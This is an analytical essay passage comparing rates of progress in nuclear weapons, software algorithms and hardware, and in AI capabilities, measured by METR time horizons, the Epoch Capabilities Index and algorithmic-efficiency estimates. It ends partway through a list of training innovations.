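*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best energy per kilogram of nuclear weapons at about 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times in 1960. This 1,100-fold increase in 15 years gives a k of 47 per cent and a doubling time of about 18 months. The largest yield grew at a similar pace, from 20 kilotons to the Tsar Bomba's 50,000 in 16 years. On both measures, nuclear weapons improved faster in this period than computer chips do at a doubling every two years.

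Then both measures levelled off. Nobody has tested a larger bomb than the Tsar Bomba. In 1987 the weapon designer Theodore Taylor wrote that the best strategic warheads had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, and that American weapons had probably come close to the practical limit. A bomb always blows itself apart before all its fuel has reacted. If the pace of 1945 to 1960 had continued, the best weapon would have passed 50 kilotons per kilogram by about 1965, which is physically impossible because pure fusion fuel can't release more than that.

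Military needs, as well as physics, caused the levelling off. In 1962, after a series of tests, American officials thought they might be able to get 50,000 kilotons from a 4,500 kg weapon, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, nearly twice the highest ratio Taylor reported. The United States never built it, because very large bombs were awkward to carry and more accurate missiles could destroy their targets with smaller warheads. Designers turned to warheads of a few hundred kilotons or less, light enough for one missile to carry several. The weapons left in the American stockpile in 2013 yielded between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, so even the best of them had a lower ratio than the best weapon of 1960.

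### The energy gap and the critical mass

A nuclear explosion requires more than a critical mass of uranium or plutonium. Below that threshold, too few of the neutrons released by splitting atoms split others to sustain the reaction, but above it the reaction grows explosively. Some writers on AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have used this as an analogy for an AI system that suddenly becomes able to improve itself.

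Grace argues that the threshold explains very little of the 7,000-year jump. Older explosives also work by chain reactions. In 1945 the source of energy changed from chemical reactions to nuclear ones, and nothing in nature lies between the two. Grace also considers whether the critical mass prevented weak nuclear weapons from filling the gap. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have added about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

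Taylor's figures support Grace's view. The least efficient fission warheads yielded about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, 500 times as much as TNT. A first bomb that inefficient would still have been a jump of about 4,900 years of progress. The threshold may explain why there was no small trial version, but the energy gap between fission and TNT explains most of the jump's size.

The circumstances of the war probably made the first bombs more useful than first versions usually are. The Manhattan Project's scientists needed a working weapon quickly, and their material was too scarce to use up on trial devices, so they solved many practical problems before they tested a device. The first lasers, by contrast, had little practical use, even though the laser had a similarly large physical advantage over older light sources.

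### Can a change of measure remove any jump?

Some critics reject this kind of research altogether because, for any invention, an investigator can find some measure and some period that make progress look smooth. With nuclear weapons, the investigator can measure explosive power per dollar instead of per kilogram. If every history can be made to fit gradual progress, no history could disprove the claim that progress is gradual. These critics would rather start from physics. Measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century gave a better idea of the energy available from the nucleus than any graph of chemical explosives could.

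AI Impacts' own results partly support them. It separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton a machine cleans per worker. Features had 4.6 discontinuities per trend and the measures closer to purpose had 0.3, so the choice of measure greatly affects how often jumps appear. The choice of curve matters too. Royal Navy battleships show eleven jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 when compared with the usual linear or exponential trends. They show no jump of more than ten years' progress when compared with a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

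Defenders of the research reply that they are studying what usually happens and why exceptions occur, not claiming a law, and they count nuclear weapons as an exception. The cost figures don't erase the 7,000-year jump in energy per kilogram, because they measure something else. A finance ministry comparing explosives in 1946 would have seen no savings from nuclear weapons, while an air force planning how many aircraft to send over a city would have seen a gain of several thousandfold. Investigators can avoid picking a convenient measure by first deciding whose decision the comparison should inform.

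## Has software in general improved faster than hardware?

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to compare weapons, computer chips and programs on one scale, since patents exist for every technology. They sorted 5.1 million U.S. patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies and estimated a yearly rate of improvement for each. By their estimates, software improves far faster than hardware. But researchers who have compared old and new programs on the same hardware report smaller and much less regular gains.

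### From patent citations to yearly rates

Each patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, and together these citations form a network. Singh and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that technologies tend to improve faster when their patents are central to this network. They turned a technology's position into a rate in five steps:

1. Patent examiners file each patent under both an American and an international classification. Singh and colleagues treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as one technology. For example, 20,575 patents fall under engines in both systems. They dropped overlaps no larger than chance would produce, and any with fewer than 100 patents.
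2. They traced chains of citations through the network and counted how often each patent lies on a chain between two others. They took this count three years after the patent was granted.
3. Citation habits differ between fields and periods, so they compared each count with the same patent's counts in 1,000 shuffled networks. The shuffling changed which patents cited each other but kept the number and age of every patent's citations. They then ranked the patents granted in each year on a scale from 0 to 1.
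4. They averaged these ranks across all the patents in a technology. Call the average X.
5. They converted X into a yearly rate k, using a formula fitted to 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured over time.

Leaving out a statistical correction for working in logarithms, the formula is

k = exp(6.217X − 4.974)

An X of 0.5 gives a k of about 15 per cent, and an X of 0.8 gives about 100 per cent. Each increase of 0.1 in X multiplies k by 1.86.

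The average technology improves at 19 per cent a year, doubling in about 3.6 years, but a few very fast technologies raise this average. More than 60 per cent of technologies improve at less than 12.5 per cent a year. Integrated chips improve at 36.5 per cent a year, and only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster. In computing and communications, 106 of 174 technologies improve faster than chips, compared with about 6 per cent elsewhere.

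| Technology | Estimated k (per cent) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Client-server network management | 229 | 3.6 months |
| Data management for online commerce | 178 | 4.7 months |
| Software for engine control | 176 | 4.7 months |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 129 | 6.5 months |
| Integrated chips | 36.5 | 1.9 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14 | 5 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8 | 7.9 years |
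| Batons, tasers and other non-explosive weapons | 2.8 | 25 years |

The 20 fastest technologies all involve software, with improvement rates from 142 to 229 per cent. The slowest 20 are mostly simple objects such as candles, handles and clothes hangers, along with the batons and tasers. Within a single industry, engine-control software has an estimated improvement rate more than twelve times that of the engine.

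The study is much less informative about weapons. Singh and colleagues named only the 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest technologies, which do not include firearms, ammunition or missiles. If these weapons form technologies of their own in the data, their rates lie between 3.4 and 142 per cent, a range too wide to be useful. Batons and tasers are a poor substitute because they have little in common with guided missiles.

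### Estimates beyond the measured range

The software rates are also less certain than they look. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) gives directly measured improvement rates of 3.1 to 65 per cent a year for about 30 technologies, and the patent formula is based on those measurements. The 20 fastest technologies all have estimated rates of at least 142 per cent, more than twice the highest measured rate. Of the 50 largest technologies, 11 have estimated rates above 65 per cent.

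There is almost no data to check these estimates against. Singh and colleagues needed an indirect method because, they observe, researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods.

The shape of the formula adds to this problem, because raising X from 0.73 to 0.93 raises the estimated rate from 65 to 229 per cent a year. If the true relationship levels off beyond the measured range, the fastest software might be improving at 70 per cent a year. It would still be improving faster than chips, so the evidence supports the ranking better than it supports the rates.

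Compounding also makes the highest estimates hard to believe. At 229 per cent a year, client-server software would improve about nine billion-fold in a decade, compared with 38-fold for chips. It is hard to name anything it does that much better than it did ten years earlier. Liquid-crystal displays, which are hardware, would improve 3.6-fold every year, but no ordinary measure of a screen, such as size, resolution or price, has improved that quickly. The formula may therefore overstate the rate for any technology with very central patents.

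Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a technology explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in rates, so software doesn't rank highly just because companies patent so much of it. To test their decision to assign each patent to a single technology, they also counted each patent in every technology it belonged to. The average rate changed by less than half a percentage point, but one technology's rate changed by 76 points, so the overall distribution is more reliable than the figure for any particular technology.

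Even a perfect estimate from the patent method would combine gains from better programming with gains from faster hardware. A database, for example, answers more queries per second when its owner installs faster chips.

### Old and new programs on the same machine

Running old and new programs on the same computer separates software gains from hardware gains. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected tests of this kind, along with less controlled records, from logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. If hardware doubles performance every two years, algorithms alone would double it every two to four years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives the same range, "with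 low confidence".

Some of the best data come from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical statement true or prove that there is none. Engineers use them to check chip designs. The organisers of a regular competition publish how long each solver takes on each problem. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011:

- The best solution time fell by an average of 35 per cent over two years. This is a k of about 22 per cent, below the 35 per cent of Moore's law.
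- The rate was about 14 per cent from 2007 to 2009 and 45 per cent from 2009 to 2011. The organisers changed computers before the 2011 competition, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.
- Solution times fell by 24 per cent a year for problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9 per cent a year for those that had taken less than one second.

Examples picked in hindsight look far more impressive. The solver researcher João Marques-Silva reported a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup. He chose his examples to show rapid progress, and it is unclear which computers he used.

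In 2020 the computer scientists Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran modern satisfiability solvers on twenty-year-old computers and twenty-year-old solvers on modern computers. They concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

The results are similar in chess. Programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Grace attributes around half of this gain to hardware, though the estimates are noisy. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 rates about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. A lead of that size means winning roughly three-quarters of the points in a match. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points.

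### Integer programming

The fastest sustained gains in Grace's report come from integer programming, the search for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, who developed the solver CPLEX, tested versions released from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently on one type of computer. Grace summarises the results for solvers like this as speed roughly doubling every year, a k of 69 per cent. That is twice the rate of Moore's law, not counting any improvement in the computers.

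Better algorithms made a production-planning problem roughly 44,000 times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Grace thinks this example was very likely chosen because its speedup was so large.

Algorithms for one type of linear programming, the simpler version of the problem without whole-number restrictions, became 3,300 times faster in a period ending in 2004, while hardware became 1,600 times faster. The algorithms then barely improved between 2004 and 2011.

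A later comparison by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, published in 2022, covers about two decades from 2001. Hardware became about 20 times faster, linear programming algorithms about nine times faster and integer programming algorithms about 50 times faster. The integer programming speedup corresponds to a k of about 20 per cent, well below the 69 per cent of the 1990s and early 2000s. Koch and colleagues believe their figures understate progress because the old programs couldn't solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

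Grace warns that her sources probably over-represent successes, because researchers tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most and programmers put more effort into qualities that are easy to measure. In one striking example from physics, faster computers sped up a kind of simulation of magnetic materials about a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped it up a further ten millionfold. Grace took this example from a report that argued for funding large simulations.

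### What happened to ordinary textbook problems

In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US President wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from processor speed in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council's evidence came only from solvers for linear problems. For a broader sample, they used 57 computer science textbooks to collect 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

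They compared how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, rather than timing programs. If one method needs n² steps and a newer one needs n, the newer method is n times faster. The gain is tenfold for ten items and a millionfold for a million.

One of their examples is the search for the run of consecutive numbers with the largest total. An investor might use it to find the most profitable stretch in a list of daily gains and losses. In 1977 Ulf Grenander began with a method that tries every possible start and end point and adds up the numbers between them, which takes about n³ steps. By 1982 a method from the statistician Joseph Kadane needed only about n steps, because it passes through the list once. The gain is n³ divided by n, or n². Spreading that gain over the 40 years from 1977 to 2017 gives:

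| Length of list | Total gain | Yearly rate (k) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 35 per cent | 2 years |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 69 per cent | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 104 per cent | 8 months |

The algorithms kept pace with Moore's law on a list of a thousand numbers and improved three times as fast on a list of a billion. But all the progress came in the first five years. No later method can improve on how Kadane's running time grows with n, because any method has to read all n numbers. The yearly rate is therefore an average of a few large jumps and 35 years without progress, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly.

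Sherry and Thompson made the same kind of calculation for 110 of the families and compared the results with a standard test of processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Families faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1 million | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 billion | 43 per cent | 28 per cent |

Even for problems with a billion items, more than half of the families improved more slowly than hardware. The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems.

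At the other extreme, 14 per cent of the families improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. In most of these, the first method required an exponential number of steps. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for n items, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. At a billion steps per second, a problem with 100 items would take about 40 trillion years. A method that needs n³ steps would take a thousandth of a second, a speedup that no realistic improvement in hardware could have achieved.

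One objection is that step counts of this kind leave out constant factors. For a list of n items, a method that needs 1,000n steps counts as better than one that needs n², but it is slower if the list has fewer than 1,000 items. Some ways of multiplying large tables of numbers have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses them. They therefore reconstructed step counts that included the constants for 65 per cent of the families. The gains were almost the same size, though they caution that the families they couldn't check might be different.

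### How much room is left?

The share of algorithm families that gained a better algorithm fell from about a third in the 1970s to 7 per cent in the 2010s. Researchers may have already found the easy improvements, or moved on to other kinds of problem. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) tested another explanation, that many algorithms are already as good as they can be.

Mathematicians can prove such a limit for sorting by counting possible orders. A list of n different numbers can be in n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison of two numbers has two possible answers, so it can at best halve the number of orders that remain. Any method that sorts by comparing numbers therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows in proportion to n log n. Mergesort, which repeatedly splits a list and merges the sorted parts, already achieves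 that rate of growth.

Liu found that 64 per cent of the 113 families had reached their limit in this sense, and another 15 per cent were close to it. Only four could still improve enough to make an impossible calculation practical. Some of the limits rest on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. A 2026 paper from the same research group, citing Liu's thesis and a later working paper, puts the share at the limit at around half.

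Programmers can still speed up an optimal algorithm by reducing its constant factors, exploiting patterns in the data that the worst case doesn't have, or accepting a slightly wrong answer. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the last approach has helped.

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops, is one of software's successes. Finding the exact answer for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

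Approximation has brought significant speedups for only about 20 per cent of the 118 problems that Li and colleagues studied. When they calculated yearly improvement at particular problem sizes, 85 to 90 per cent of problems showed no noticeable gain, while several improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. Allowing larger errors made little difference. However, approximate methods are still improving, whereas progress on exact methods peaked in the 1970s.

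Neural networks produce approximate answers, so Li and colleagues also suggest that if few textbook problems have approximations with guaranteed accuracy, many of the functions that AI systems learn will probably lack such guarantees too. This is a reason to doubt AI systems' worst-case reliability, but it is weaker evidence about how well they perform on typical tasks.

Software has made even less progress in saving memory. Li and colleagues summarise earlier work that found minimal improvement in memory use for 80 per cent of the problems.

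### Why the estimates disagree

Converting the results to doubling times shows how far apart they are. For comparison, the estimated doubling time for integrated chips is 1.9 years.

| Source | Software | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 20 fastest technologies, estimated from patents | 4 to 6 months |
| Grace | Integer programming, from 1991 | about 1 year |
| Grace | Satisfiability solvers, 2007–2011 | about 3 years |
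| Sherry and Thompson | Median textbook problem, 1 billion items | 2.8 years |
| Sherry and Thompson | Median textbook problem, 1 million items | 5 years |
| Sherry and Thompson | Median textbook problem, 1,000 items | 12 years |

Only the patent estimates suggest that software as a whole has improved much faster than chips, and they are the least direct evidence. They cover everything that a commercial field can do, including new functions and the benefits of faster computers. The textbook study holds the problem, the computer and the accuracy of the answer fixed. It would not count connecting a million more users to a network or adding a way to pay online, though both are improvements in the ordinary sense.

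The textbook study also leaves out some progress that shows up in solver tests. Every known exact method for satisfiability or integer programming still needs an exponential number of steps in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count replacing one exponential method with another as no effective improvement. But the problems that airlines and chip designers solve are rarely the worst case, and solvers have become far faster on them.

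Hardware progress also increases the measured contribution of software. Faster computers let people attempt larger problems, where better algorithms usually bring larger gains. Testing old and new programs on today's problems therefore usually shows more algorithmic progress than testing them on the small problems of the 1980s.

The averages also depend on how much weight each problem gets. Sherry and Thompson give every algorithm family equal weight, although some use far more of the world's computing time than others. An airline that spends most of its computing time on integer programming has probably gained more from software than from hardware. A company that mostly sorts records has depended much more on faster machines, because sorting algorithms have improved little since John von Neumann devised mergesort in 1945.

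## How fast does AI improve, and how much of that is software?

Researchers can measure how much sorting programs have improved by running an old one and a new one on the same list. AI models such as those behind ChatGPT are harder to compare, because they do many jobs and each generation usually gets more computing power as well as better methods. Researchers therefore measure total progress first, then estimate how much of it came from software.

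### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself usually finishes several times faster.

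METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with answers that a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

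P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. P is 80 per cent when (t/h)^b equals 0.25, so the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent one, and much shorter when b is small.

The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

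Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives these horizons for two models from Anthropic, another AI company, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

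In three months the 50 per cent horizon rose 2.4-fold, but the 80 per cent horizon rose only 1.4-fold. The intervals are also wide enough that the newer model might be hardly better than the older one, so a trend across many models is more reliable than a comparison of two.

### How quickly horizons double

The trend itself depends on the starting date. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates, called *Time Horizon 1.1*, from a larger set of tasks:

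| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

People can therefore cite METR for a doubling time of either six months or three. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's earlier task set gave a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The doubling times in the table predate that correction.

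By the spring, METR was running out of hard tasks. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop below half.

In November 2026 METR published new results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. According to press reports that Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth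 a year.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that growth this fast is temporary. Developers have been putting more of their computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of that computing, they can't keep raising the share so quickly. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and the November figure doesn't clearly show one yet.

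The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. It could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the published data can't rule out.

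### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. The people who attempted the tasks had little background knowledge of them, so METR compares their times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

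For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly on them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

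Results from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That puts the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work at a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real jobs, and that the gap is growing.

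The size of the gap is convincing, but its growth is less certain. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If the newer tasks are harder, the success rate understates the improvement.

### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Each one is informative for only a short time, because early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this formula to all of them at once:

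score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues set D to 0 and a to 1 for WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula therefore predicts scores on WinoGrande of 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26 per cent for GPT-4 and 50 per cent for GPT-5.

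The formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. If each shares a different benchmark with a third model, the formula can place all three on one scale.

The published index uses larger numbers. Globaia, which charts the data, says that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that older scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The overall score doesn't show that the models are somewhat specialised. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

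The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that scores for models without this feature have risen by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

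Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026, and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research.

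Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as iXBT also reported, which is slightly above Epoch AI's 14 but far from double.

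### Why index points are not doublings

The index and the original scale both have arbitrary zero points, so percentage differences between scores mean nothing. On the index, GPT-5 scores 10 per cent higher than o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. On the original scale, where the two score 2.65 and 2.16, GPT-5 is 23 per cent higher. A model that scored 300 on the index would not be twice as capable as GPT-5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

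Even the differences between scores are hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature are. Benchmarks can show which model is better, but not by how much.

The same benchmark results can show steady growth, a doubling every 15 months or a doubling every four months, depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that C rises in a straight line, by about 0.55 a year, which means exp(C) would double every 15 months. Publishing exp(C) instead of C would keep the models in the same order and fit the data just as well, once the formula changed to match. Ho and colleagues also found that METR's horizons grow roughly in proportion to exp(3.69C), which doubles every four months.

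Epoch AI's finding that the pace of progress nearly doubled after April 2024 relies on a point representing the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours and don't have this problem, show a 40 per cent acceleration around October 2024. Progress has therefore probably accelerated, but the size of the acceleration depends on the measure.

### Better chips, more chips and longer training

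In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and separated the effect of better hardware from that of larger budgets. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, a k of 92 per cent. Each year, owners bought about 60 per cent more chips, and the performance of each chip rose by about 60 per cent.

But the hardware cost of these machines doubled every year, a k of 69 per cent. Subtracting this from 92 per cent leaves 23 per cent for hardware price-performance, which therefore doubled about every three years. Better price-performance accounted for only a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounted for the rest. By this measure, AI hardware improved more slowly than the 35 per cent a year of Moore's law.

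Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, grew even faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year for notable models, which is a k of 141 per cent and a doubling time of six months. Developers can increase training compute without buying a larger machine by training for longer or using more of the machine's capacity.

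That estimate dates from 2024, and growth has been less regular since. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, after it has learned from a very large body of text in pretraining.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

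The simplest way to measure software progress in AI is to fix a score and track how much computing is needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this with the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They found that the computing needed to train a model to match it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 15 or 16 months.

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate software progress in language models. They collected the training compute, release date and score of hundreds of models published since 2012, then fitted a formula in which performance depends on compute and time. They counted any improvement that compute couldn't explain as software progress. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year.

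Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on the study, calls this clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Ho describes other weaknesses in this kind of research. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a long-term trend. Some researchers pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and draw a line through them. One such estimate, based on only a handful of models per line, put the reduction in computing at 30,000-fold a year.

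More recent estimates are higher than those of 2020 to 2024. According to Epoch AI's summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the combined scale behind the Epoch index and found that developers needed about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. The paper's range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, estimated that the computing needed to match an earlier model's capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho, one of the paper's authors, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

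The growth rates of computing and efficiency add, so each estimate implies a share for software. The last column assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year:

| Estimate | Fall in computing needed per year | Yearly rate (k) | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 74 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 104 per cent | 42 per cent |
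| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 179 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 230 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | 277 to 409 per cent | 66 to 74 per cent |

The lowest central estimate of how fast AI software improves, 74 per cent a year, is more than three times the 23 per cent for hardware price-performance. This is fairly strong evidence that software has improved faster than hardware price-performance. The evidence that software has contributed more to AI progress than hardware and spending together is much weaker, with central estimates of software's share ranging from about a third to three-quarters.

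Comparisons between individual models give some support to the lower half of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from comparisons like this.

Most of the estimates cover post-training poorly, because companies publish little about how much computing it uses. In 2025 Ho and a colleague estimated that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But these models cost much more to run, and measures of training efficiency leave that out. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks without making them much more useful, which would make software progress look faster than it is.

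### Innovations that save more on larger models

The shares in the table depend on the assumption that better software and more computing contribute separately. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more computing it needed. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of model, but the actual gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

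Their total reached only about 76-fold, even after they added generous estimates from other research for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of this difference by two innovations that save more as models grow:

- Around 2017 developers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with Transformers, which process all the words in a passage together.
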